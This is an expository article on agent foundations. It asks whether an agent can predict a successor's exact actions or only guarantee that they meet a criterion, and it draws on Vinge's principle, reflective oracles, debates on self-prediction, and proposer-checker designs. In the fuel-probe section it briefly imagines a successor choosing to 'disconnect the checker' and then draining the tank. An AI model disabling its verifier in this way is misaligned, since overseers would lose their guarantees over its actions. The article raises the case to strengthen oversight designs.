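# Predicting a Future Self's Exact Actions, and Predicting Only the Criterion They Satisfy

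## Knowing the action and knowing the criterion it satisfies

Agent foundations is the branch of AI theory that uses logic, probability and decision theory to study how an idealised agent should reason about itself and its surroundings. One standing problem concerns an agent that can rewrite its own code or build another agent to carry on its work. Before doing either, the agent has to judge whether its future self or successor will act well. It could try to predict the exact actions this later agent will take, or it could establish only that all of them will meet some fixed condition. It is possible to have either kind of knowledge without the other.

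The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Chess and Informatics*, an outline history of computer chess, gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact moves or Kasparov's replies, but they knew how the program chose a move. It searched the tree of possible continuations, estimated how promising each option was, and played the one with the highest estimate. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, this knowledge let the programmers form a well-justified but abstract belief that the program was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end.

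### Terms

An agent is anything that takes in information and selects what to do in response, such as a person or a chess program. An observation is a piece of information the agent receives. An action is one of the options open to the agent, including doing nothing. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. A chess program's policy amounts to a table with a move for every possible position, though the program computes each entry only when that position comes up.

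The successor is whichever agent acts later. It may be the present agent, modified or unmodified, or a newly built one. Self-modification is an action that changes how the agent will choose later actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent can in principle change its own code if it is physically part of its environment and has actuators as versatile as arms and fingers.

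A criterion is a fixed condition that an action, its outcome or the rule producing it may or may not satisfy. "Is a legal move" is a criterion for actions, "ends in a win" for outcomes, and "selects moves by searching for a win" for rules. It matters which of these someone claims to know, because Deep Blue's programmers could be sure that it would search for a win but not that it would win. As a reader noted under Arbital's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov had won the previous match, in 1996, by 4 to 2, though the program was searching for wins then too.

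### Two kinds of knowledge

Take some situation in which the successor will have to act, and some criterion C. The two kinds of knowledge are:

- **Exact prediction:** there is a specific action *a* of which the agent knows "my successor will do *a*".
- **Criterion guarantee:** the agent knows "for every action *a*, if my successor does *a*, then *a* satisfies C".

Let K stand for "the agent knows that", D(*a*) for "the successor does *a*" and C(*a*) for "*a* satisfies the criterion C". Exact prediction is then ∃*a* K(D(*a*)), and a criterion guarantee is K(∀*a* (D(*a*) → C(*a*))). In the first formula the quantifier is outside the K, so there must be a particular action that the agent knows its successor will do. In the second it is inside, so the agent need not have any particular action in mind. The first formula is easy to confuse with K(∃*a* D(*a*)), where the quantifier is inside the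 K and the agent knows only that its successor will do something. Someone can similarly know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one.

Someone can predict an exact action without knowing whether it satisfies the criterion C. Suppose a weak chess player has a copy of her opponent's program and runs it on the current position. If the program is deterministic, she now knows the move, but she may still have no idea whether it is good. To guarantee that the move is sound, she would also need to know that it satisfies C, and she is bad at evaluating moves.

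An agent can also know that its action will meet a criterion without knowing what the action will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. A guarantee that the criterion will be met gives an exact prediction only when a single action meets the criterion and the agent can tell which action that is, as when a chess player has only one legal move.

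The passenger's confidence rests on three premises that Yudkowsky spells out: the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. If one of these is false, the forecast loses its support. Knowing that the driver's actions will satisfy the criterion takes far fewer facts than knowing which way he will turn at each junction, but the passenger still needs grounds for believing those few facts about the driver. The two definitions don't specify how strong the grounds must be. In parts of the literature, "the agent knows" means that the agent has a formal proof, and elsewhere it means only that the agent assigns a high probability.

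### Forecasts that put probabilities on actions

A forecast can say something about an action without naming it exactly. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses such partial forecasts using the example of a weak chess player facing Kasparov. The player can still say that some opening moves are likelier than others, and that Kasparov will not walk into a mate on the next move. He can even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that the moves he gives a 10% probability are played about 10% of the time. The simplest way to be calibrated is to assume total ignorance and, if there are 37 legal moves, give each a probability of 1/37. A better forecaster can also discriminate, putting more of the probability on the moves that Kasparov goes on to make. When a forecaster can justifiably put all the probability on one move, the forecast is an exact prediction.

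A limited reasoner cannot work out how likely a player is to meet a criterion, such as winning, by assigning probabilities to the player's moves and following each to its consequences. Yudkowsky shows why by imagining a machine that picks each move at random, using exactly the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's move in that position. His forecasts for the machine and for Kasparov are identical on every turn, yet he expects to beat the machine easily and to lose badly to Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* repeats the experiment with Deep Blue and a randomised double, RandomBlue. It adds that an onlooker who sees RandomBlue make a move that looked improbable concludes that it has blundered, but concludes that the same move is better than it looked if Deep Blue makes it.

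Suppose, with invented numbers for a single turn, that an onlooker gives move *x* a 90 percent chance of being played and move *z* a 10 percent chance, and thinks *x* has a 60 percent chance of being a winning move and *z* a 10 percent chance. RandomBlue's choice carries no information about which moves win, so the chance that it plays a winner is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55 percent. Deep Blue plays *z* only if its search rated *z* above every alternative, so seeing it play *z* might lead the onlooker to raise the chance that *z* wins to 80 percent. Seeing it play *x* might likewise raise the chance that *x* wins to 65 percent. The chance that Deep Blue plays a winner is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 66.5 percent. The move probabilities are the same for both players, but the chances of playing a winner differ because the onlooker also knows how each player selects its move.

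All this depends on the limits of the onlooker's reasoning. A logically omniscient reasoner, which knows every logical consequence of what it knows, would already know each move's value and learn nothing about it from Deep Blue's choice. Real reasoners do not know all these consequences, so they can be more confident about a result than about the actions that lead to it.

Readers of the 2008 essays objected that this was unremarkable. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* said that with a thermostat set to 20°C, he could predict the temperature but not when the heating would come on, since that depended on the weather and the number of people in the room. Another brought up pinball, where the ball always ends in the hole even though nobody can predict its path. The thermostat is a fair point because it shows that a criterion guarantee requires only a process that adjusts its actions to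 reach a result, not a clever successor. Pinball is a weaker comparison because, as a third commenter replied, someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out from those odds alone that the ball would drop, but could not work out who wins from the odds on each of Kasparov's moves.

### Vinge's principle

The idea began as a remark about fiction. In a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge recalled trying to write about a human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge advised other writers to keep such characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later condensed this into a rule he called Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly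 smarter than their authors. An author can easily write that the genius's plan succeeded, but working out the plan takes intelligence that the author lacks.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays extended the idea from characters to chess players and machines. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff introduced it to the formal study of self-modifying agents as the "Vingean principle". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the name to a 1993 essay by Vinge on how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents. In the research that followed, the criterion took on a technical role. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the agents in the 2013 work as having to prove that their actions "achieve some criteria" before taking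 them.

"Vingean uncertainty" is Arbital's term for the state of mind of someone who, watching a sufficiently capable agent, grows less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If it could, it would play equally well by making the moves it predicted. The principle also includes a consequence for self-modification: an agent must usually approve a successor's design without knowing the successor's exact actions.

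The word "usually" allows for exceptions. In a simple, closed game, the best play may already be known, and then an expert successor's moves are predictable. A reader of the Arbital article asked whether someone could predict every Deep Blue move by working through its computations on paper. In principle, someone could. This is consistent with Arbital's wording, which says that a programmer gives up the ability to predict the moves without machine aid, and the reader conceded that the calculation would take an unfeasible amount of time.

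### Mentioning actions only inside quantifiers

Formal work on successors turns Vinge's principle into a rule about what the agent's reasoning may contain. The rule comes from the theory of tiling agents. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves or successors, and the name comes from the picture of a repeating pattern of tiles. The rule is that the successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, that is, only under phrases such as "for every" and "there is some". A sentence of the permitted kind runs:

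> For every observation *o* and every action *a*: if the successor, on receiving *o*, does *a*, then *a* satisfies C.

A sentence such as "on seeing this position, the successor will advance its queen's pawn" breaks the rule, because it names one observation and one action.

A simple example shows how reasoning can still make progress under such a restriction. Suppose a chess program lists the legal moves in the current position, then returns one of them using a ranking too complicated to follow. Every move it returns is on the list, and every move on the list is legal, so the program always makes legal moves. This argument takes two steps no matter how many positions chess contains, and it doesn't depend on identifying any particular position or move. It doesn't show whether the moves are good, though, and a useful criterion will generally be much harder to establish than legality.

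The rule applies to the theorist modeling the agent as well as to the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the simplest tools for reasoning about plans, such as working backwards from the last decision, let the parent check what its successor would do in each case. A model built that way leaves out the difficulty, since a parent able to make all those checks would already have done its successor's thinking. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning that follows the rule "Vingean reflection".

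An agent may need to reason this way even when it is not dramatically rewriting itself. When it decides whether to think for one more minute, it also relies on computations whose results it does not yet have. Yudkowsky remarks in *Vingean reflection* (2016) that a chess player able to model itself would not spend the minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. However, the player cannot list those thoughts beforehand.

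*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy version of the problem. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor, in which case X is given Y's source code. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. X could safely win by refusing all successors, but that would be useless for an agent meant to improve itself. Before accepting one, X has to determine whether every program in an unlimited chain would say yes to chocolate, when it has only the first program's code and most of the others have not been written. The example raises the question of what would justify an agent in approving code whose outputs it has not seen.

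## Why an agent usually cannot predict its own future actions

The most direct way to vet a successor would be to work out what it will do in every situation and check each action. There are four obstacles to this. Computing the successor's decisions may take too long, the successor may react to the forecast, it will learn things the present agent does not know, and it may reason better than the present agent. These obstacles depend on different assumptions, so only some of them may apply to a given successor.

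### The cost of computing a decision early

Suppose a program takes T steps of computation to reach a decision. Running the program on the same input will predict that decision, but this also takes T steps. An agent that simulates its future self this way therefore saves no computation.

This may be worth doing for one important decision, but a successor will make many. Suppose an agent has an hour to decide whether to approve a successor that will spend a minute on each of a million decisions. On the same hardware, the agent can replay only sixty of them in that hour, and replaying them all would take almost two years.

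Some programs have shortcuts. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. However, no program P can predict the yes-or-no output of every other program in far less time than that program takes to run. For any P, we can write a program D that runs P on D's own code for up to T steps. If P answers within that time, D outputs the opposite; otherwise, D outputs "no". Any answer that P gives within T steps is therefore wrong. A later answer may be right, but D itself takes only about T steps plus the overhead of running P inside it, so P saves at most that overhead.

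D is a contrived program written to defeat P. The proof shows that an agent cannot count on finding a shortcut, but a particular successor may still have one.

The problem gets worse when a decision includes a simulation of itself. Suppose the decision takes T steps, including a full simulation of itself and then at least one step that uses the result. The simulation alone takes T steps, so the whole decision takes at least T + 1, which contradicts the assumption. A program written this way would start one simulation inside another without end and never act.

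In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe the same loop between two players who have each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program finishes. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a universal computer can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

An agent avoids the loop if its successor's decision doesn't involve simulating anyone. But if each successor will vet the next by simulation, the present agent has to simulate all of them before it can approve the first.

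### Agents that defy the forecast

Even a predictor with unlimited computing power can fail to predict an agent's action if the agent sees the prediction before acting. Suppose the agent's rule is to do something other than what was predicted. Then every definite prediction it sees will be false, even if the rule is deterministic and only one line long.

The game Matching Pennies gives two players a reason to behave like this. Each chooses heads or tails. One player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues ask what would happen if both players were deterministic programs and each could work out the other's choice. Suppose the player who wants a match is going to choose heads. The other will foresee this and choose tails. The first player will foresee that and also choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to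 choose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a short essay on free choice, makes the more general claim that it may be impossible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she decides without randomness.

A forecaster can correctly predict an agent that defies forecasts by keeping the forecast from it. This is harder when the agent is the forecaster's own future self, which will normally remember the forecast. But a future self with the same goals usually has no reason to defy the forecast. If it always did what was forecast, every forecast of its actions would be true.

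Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to keep forecasts consistent when programs can react to them. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. Their oracle O takes a program M and a number *p*, and answers 1 or 0 to the question of whether M returns 1 with a probability above *p*. M may itself consult the same oracle. They call the oracle "reflective" if, for every program M that is sure to finish and return 0 or 1, its answers obey two rules:

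- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.

When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer either way and may choose at random.

Now let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M is more likely than not to return 1, and then returns the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making 1 − *q* equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making 1 − *q* equal to 1, also a contradiction. Therefore *q* = 1/2, which means the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and M returns 1 half the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein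 (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer M's query this way.

The contradiction disappears because the oracle no longer makes a definite forecast. Anyone can work out that M returns 1 with probability 1/2, but not what it will return on the next run. The oracle can still give a definite answer in cases where the program doesn't contradict its forecast. Fallenstein and colleagues describe an agent that gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. The agent asks the oracle about a coin whose bias depends on the difference in utility between the two actions. If $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 has a utility of 0.75, the coin comes up 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. Since this is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. The oracle may randomise only if the two actions have equal utility.

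Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, but no program can compute one exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one through a series of guesses that converge on its answers, though nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. If an agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the universe, including the agent itself, its predictions converge on the true probabilities. But the agent again learns only a probability for each action, which need not be close to 0 or 1.

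### Observations that have not arrived yet

An agent may know its successor's policy and still not know what the successor will do, because the action also depends on what the successor observes. Suppose the successor's rule is to sell some shares tomorrow if the price is above $50 and to keep them otherwise. The present agent knows this rule but not tomorrow's price. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the price will be above $50, it should assign a 70 percent probability to selling. More generally, the probability of an action is the total probability of the observations for which the policy prescribes it.

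More computing power would not help here, because the agent is missing a fact about the world, not about the program. But the difficulty only affects forecasts that don't specify the observation. The agent can already predict that its successor will sell if the price is $60, and some formal models of self-modification assume that the agent knows its future policy in this way. If the policy prescribes the same action whatever happens, the agent can predict that action without knowing the observation.

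Listing every such conditional forecast soon becomes impractical. A successor's action can depend on everything it has seen, and if it makes one of two possible observations each day, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days. Choosing a policy in advance is harder still. With four actions and only ten possible observations, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or just over a million. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises this as an objection to theories in which an agent chooses the best response to every observation in advance. The agent would have to search a much larger space at a time when it is smaller and knows less than it will later.

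People usually cannot predict their exact future actions, so they leave the details until later. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone visiting a new city might plan a driving route but not individual steps. She trusts her future self to work those out when she gets there.

### The ability gap

Vinge's principle rests on the argument that a weak chess player who could predict a strong player's moves without help could play equally well by making them. The argument assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it. This holds for chess but not for tennis, where a spectator might correctly predict every serve and be unable to hit one. The argument also allows most of the strong player's moves to be predictable, since the weak player might foresee 38 of 40 and lose because of the other two. And it doesn't apply to someone who can run the strong player's program, because she and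 her computer together do play as well as the strong player. The only obstacle to her predicting the moves is the computation needed to run the program.

An agent that wants to improve itself deliberately creates a gap in ability between itself and its successor. Demski and Garrabrant remark that successors and tools are worth making only if they are more capable than the agent that makes them. They compare this to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The helper has to be more capable in some sense, but this seems to make the one being helped a poor supervisor.

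### Successors whose actions are predictable

Exact prediction is still possible in some cases. If a successor only looks up each observation in a table and takes the action listed there, anyone with a copy of the table can predict its action by reading the same entry. Chess programs use tables of this kind for endings with up to seven pieces, and a beginner who knows how the program breaks ties between equally good moves can use them to predict perfect play. The beginner doesn't need to be able to find the moves because someone else has already computed them.

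A successor may also be simpler than its maker. An engineer designing an airbag controller can predict that it will fire at any deceleration above a threshold. The controller is no better than the engineer at judging when an airbag should open, but it is worth building because it reacts much faster than a person could. So a successor can be predictable and still useful if its advantage is speed or location.

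Even a strong successor is predictable when its situation leaves it only one reasonable action. If a chess player has only one move that avoids immediate checkmate, a much weaker opponent may predict that move. The opponent may still have no idea what the stronger player will do after that.

### Can someone predict a choice while making it?

In a related philosophical debate about ordinary decisions, Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person cannot predict an action while she is deciding whether to take it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak and a strong form of this thesis. On the weak form, someone who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong form, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main philosophers to defend, she does not give them probabilities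 at all.

Spohn's argument relies on the common practice of measuring probabilities by bets. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $45, a bet that pays $100 if an event happens, her probability for the event is 45 percent. But a person can win a bet on her own action by doing it. Suppose she values action B at 4 units more than action A. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, she gains 5 by taking it and doing A, which is more than the 4 she gives up by not doing B. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same but she gains only 2, so she turns it down. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so Spohn concludes that it cannot express a probability.

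Rabinowicz objects that she should take the first bet only if she is certain that she will then do A, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty about her own rational choice. He accepts a modified version of the argument, in which the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to act. But he takes this to show that bets are sometimes a bad way to measure probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist.

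Levi's own argument also starts from a bet. Suppose someone prefers *a* to *b* and, while choosing between them, is offered a bet that she will choose *a*. She can accept the bet and then choose *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full payout. If bets measure probabilities, she must be certain that she will choose *a*. By the weak thesis, *b* is then not really an option for her. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so only rational options would be available, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

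According to Rabinowicz, willingness to accept a bet together with an action does not imply willingness to accept the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be prepared to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that such doubts do not arise in Levi's own example, because accepting the bet and choosing *a* is a single option that the person can carry out. He agreed that she may assign a probability to *a* if she considers the bet separately, since she is then no longer deliberating about *a*. Levi considers probabilities for one's own options useless for making the decision, but he denied having claimed that they are incoherent in themselves.

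Spohn had likewise argued that someone making a choice needs to know how good each option is, not how likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz thinks these probabilities can be useful. Someone who is very unlikely to pick an option may reasonably spend less time considering it. The probabilities also help explain why some decisions are hard to settle. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. The more the man leans towards one city, the more likely it seems that Death will be waiting there, and the better the other city looks, so his changing forecast of his own choice keeps him undecided.

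In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. One of his objections is that an agent's probabilities for her options would have to vanish when she began deliberating and reappear when she finished, without any new evidence. Other probabilities would vanish too. A man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could not give a probability to her worrying. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. She has since found new evidence and is thinking it over in the garden. Reporting her confidence as 75 percent would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at another figure. Liu and Price think deliberation is similar, because an agent who deliberates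 is updating her beliefs about what she will do. They admit that the thesis is trivially false if "credence" is defined broadly enough, so the dispute is partly about words.

In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova describes a broader version of the thesis, under which a deliberating person should ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against such a blanket ban, but allows that standards for how an ideal person would act keep some force even for someone who expects to fall short of them.

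Formal work on agents gives a better reason for an agent not to be certain of its choice while it is still choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Suppose it calculates each option's value from the probability of each outcome given that option, and it is already certain that it won't take the $10. Taking the $10 then has a probability of 0, so the agent has to divide 0 by 0 to calculate that option's value. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent of a certain design, if it searches long enough for proofs, will prove this sentence and take the $5 because of it. These failures show that knowing a choice while making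 it can be harmful, not merely useless. But both come from particular ways of evaluating options, so they don't prove that every agent must be ignorant of the choice it is making.

### Present choices and future ones

An agent deciding whether to approve a successor is mainly concerned with later choices, and Levi allows forecasts of those. He said that someone facing a series of choices may assign probabilities now to what she will choose later, just as she may for another person's choices. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn at one point seemed to consider extending Levi's ban to future actions, but this would be much harder to defend. People predict their own future behaviour all the time, for example when they buy food for the week.

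There is a complication when the present choice affects the later one, as self-modification usually does. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to install an update. It thinks that its future self will sell its shares with a probability of 90 percent if it installs the update, and 30 percent if it does not. If it also gives selling an overall probability of 60 percent, it has implicitly given a probability to its present choice:

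P(install) = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis therefore rules out unconditional probabilities for any event that depends on the present choice. The agent may still use the two conditional probabilities, 90 and 30 percent, to compare the options. So even someone who accepts the strong thesis can use forecasts to decide about a successor.

A person can also know what she will do by deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that a decision gives someone a view of her future based on her reasons for acting, whereas a prediction is based on evidence of what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists who have put a chip in someone's brain tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk because she believes them, without having decided to go. An agent that decides today what to do tomorrow may know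 its future action without predicting it, but only if it has reason to think its future self will stick to the decision.

### When the two kinds of knowledge coincide

Classical decision theory usually assumes logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game will do when he presses a button.

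Suppose a logically omniscient agent knows the probabilities and payoffs in a decision its future self will face. It also knows that its future self is rational, meaning that it will follow a policy with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). If only one policy is optimal, the agent can compute it and so know what its future self will do after every observation. Demski and Garrabrant explain that for such an agent, knowing that its future actions are rational amounts to knowing which policy it will follow.

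The criterion guarantee gives an exact prediction here because only one policy meets the criterion and logical omniscience lets the agent find it. A limited reasoner could accept the same guarantee but be unable to find the policy. Similarly, a chess player who knows that her opponent will play perfectly still doesn't know the next move in most positions.

Even an ideal reasoner sometimes knows what criterion its future actions will satisfy without knowing the actions themselves. If two actions are equally good, it may know only that its future self will take one of them. If it doesn't know what its future self will observe, it can predict the policy but not the action. Unlimited computing power also doesn't remove the contradiction in Matching Pennies, where each player's choice depends on a forecast of the other's.

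Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, a robot who is part of the world she is reasoning about and too small to hold an accurate model of it. Emmy might have good reason to believe that her future self will choose well, even though she can't compute what it will choose. The distinction between predicting an action and guaranteeing that it will meet a criterion matters mostly for agents like her.

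## How a criterion can be guaranteed without knowing the action

An agent that is too small to compute its successor's actions may still be able to prove something about the rule that will produce them. Programmers prove things like this about sorting programs. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers in a list one at a time and inserts each in its proper place among those it has already taken, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. The programmer can prove that every output will be in order, even though she doesn't know which lists people will give the program and so can't know what the outputs will be.

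Her proof uses induction, which means showing that a condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. After the program takes the first number, it has only one, so its numbers are in order. Suppose the numbers taken so far are in order. The program puts the next number after those that are no larger and before those that are larger, so they are still in order. They are therefore in order when the list runs out. Twenty different numbers can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the proof covers all of them without her having to check each one.

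Besides proving that the output is in order, the programmer has to prove that it contains exactly the numbers in the input. Otherwise, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the criterion. Insertion sort meets this second condition because it moves numbers without adding or removing any. Together, the two conditions allow only one output for each list, whereas a successor's criterion will usually allow many actions.

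The same method applies to any rule π. From the text of π, the programmer proves that every input *o* and its output π(*o*) together satisfy the criterion C, written ∀*o* C(*o*, π(*o*)). Her proof doesn't get longer as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Four things a criterion can constrain

A criterion may constrain an action, its outcome, the rule that produced it, or its value compared with the alternatives. These constraints differ in strength, as an invented chess position shows. White faces an opponent who makes no mistakes and can win only by sacrificing the queen, which takes nine moves to produce an advantage. The program playing White searches six moves ahead, finds only the loss of the queen, and chooses a quiet move that leads to a draw. A simpler program, which captures a piece whenever it can, would have taken a pawn and lost to the same opponent.

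| What the criterion constrains | Criterion | Does the program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The move is legal | Yes |
| The rule | The program searches for winning moves | Yes |
| The value compared with an alternative | The move is at least as good as the simpler program's | Yes |
| The outcome | The program wins | No |

A program that searches for winning moves is guaranteed to win only if a winning move exists, the search goes deep enough to find it, and the program keeps finding such moves until the game ends. Sometimes a programmer can prove that all these conditions hold. In an endgame with few pieces, a program can use a table to look up the winning move that leads to the quickest mate. If the table is correct and the position is winning, the program will win. Arbital describes Deep Blue as "reasoning effectively" towards a win, where "effectively" has to mean that most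 of these conditions hold.

Winning doesn't require searching for winning moves either, since a program that moves at random can win if its opponent runs out of time. How hard a comparative criterion is to meet depends on the alternative. If the simpler program plays perfectly, matching it requires perfect play. If every move loses, all legal moves are equally good, so the program can meet the criterion and still lose.

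Weaker criteria are often easier to prove. Proving that a chess program makes only legal moves requires its code and the rules of chess, while proving that it will win also requires knowing what its opponents can do.

### One proof for 10³⁰ sequences of actions

Induction also works for a successor that acts repeatedly and has many options each time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successor controls a space probe for 10 steps and has 1,000 candidate actions at each step. This gives 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible action sequences. An agent that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all.

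The probe starts with 100 units of fuel. A checker passes an action only if at least 20 units would remain afterwards. Waiting costs nothing, and the probe waits whenever the checker rejects an action. The agent can prove as follows that the tank will never hold less than 20 units:

- At the start, the tank holds 100 units, which is more than 20.
- Suppose the tank holds at least 20 units before some step. If the probe takes an action that the checker has passed, at least 20 units remain. If the probe waits, the amount stays the same. In both cases the tank holds at least 20 units after the step.
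- The tank therefore holds at least 20 units after step 1, so also after step 2, and so on up to step 10.

This rules out every sequence that would use more than 80 units, though the agent hasn't examined any sequences. The proof also shows that waiting always passes, because the tank already holds enough fuel and waiting uses none. The proof would still hold with a million candidate actions at each step, or for a flight with no fixed end.

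The proof doesn't depend on how the successor comes up with its proposals, so the guarantee would still hold if they came from a better planner, a human pilot or a random number generator. But it does require every action to go through the checker. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions is "disconnect the checker". This uses no fuel, so the checker as described would pass it, and the successor could empty the tank at the next step. The criterion therefore has to cover changes to the checker as well as fuel, for example by allowing only replacements that are at least as strict.

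The induction also requires a permitted action at every step. Suppose waiting uses 1 unit of fuel because the probe has to heat its instruments. If the tank holds exactly 20 units, even waiting will break the criterion. The agent can avoid this by making the checker require a reserve. After step *k*, at least 20 + (10 − *k*) units must remain, which is 29 after step 1 and 20 after step 10. Waiting uses 1 unit, but the required amount also falls by 1 at each step, so a probe that starts with at least 30 units can always wait.

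### Separating the proposer from the checker

A similar division of labour appears in a formal model of agents that modify themselves. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call it the "suggester-verifier architecture". The suggester is an intelligent component that the agent doesn't fully trust. After an observation *o*, it returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof that

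EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, π_fb(*o*)).

EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility of taking action *a* after observing *o*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fallback policy π_fb assigns a default action to each observation. The agent checks the proof and takes action *a* if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returns an error, the agent takes the default action.

The agent's action always meets the criterion of having at least as much EU as the default action. If the agent takes the default action, the two are equal. If it takes another action, it has a valid proof of the inequality, so the inequality is true as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The agent needs a definition of EU that it can use in proofs, but it never has to calculate EU for a particular action, just as someone can prove that 7¹⁰⁰⁰ is larger than 6¹⁰⁰⁰ without working out either number.

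The division is useful because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a few minutes. Likewise, an agent may be able to check, line by line, a proof that a plan is acceptable, even if it could not have found the plan or the proof itself. It can therefore use proposals from a more capable successor without being able to predict them.

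A better proposer may find better permitted actions, but it can't change which actions the checker permits. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, demonstrated this with an agent that repairs Boolean programs, whose variables can only be true or false. Over 36,864 paired runs, feedback from counterexamples reduced how often the agent had to call the verifier but didn't change which tasks it could complete. Changing the agent's permissions did make a new target possible, one that Lu proved no program available under the old interface could have reached. Similarly, a better planner might let the probe photograph three moons instead of one on its 80 units of fuel, but it couldn't get approval for a trip that takes 85 units, even if the trip were well worth the risk.

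A checker only blocks actions, so the agent also needs something acceptable to do when the checker rejects a proposal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) discusses this for agents built on language models, with a verifier that inspects each action before it is carried out. If the verifier refuses, the result is a "clean failure", in which nothing has happened and the agent can repair its proposal or try again. A "silent failure" is worse, because the action goes through but has a different effect from the one intended. To be useful as well as safe, the verifier must admit some actions and refuse others.

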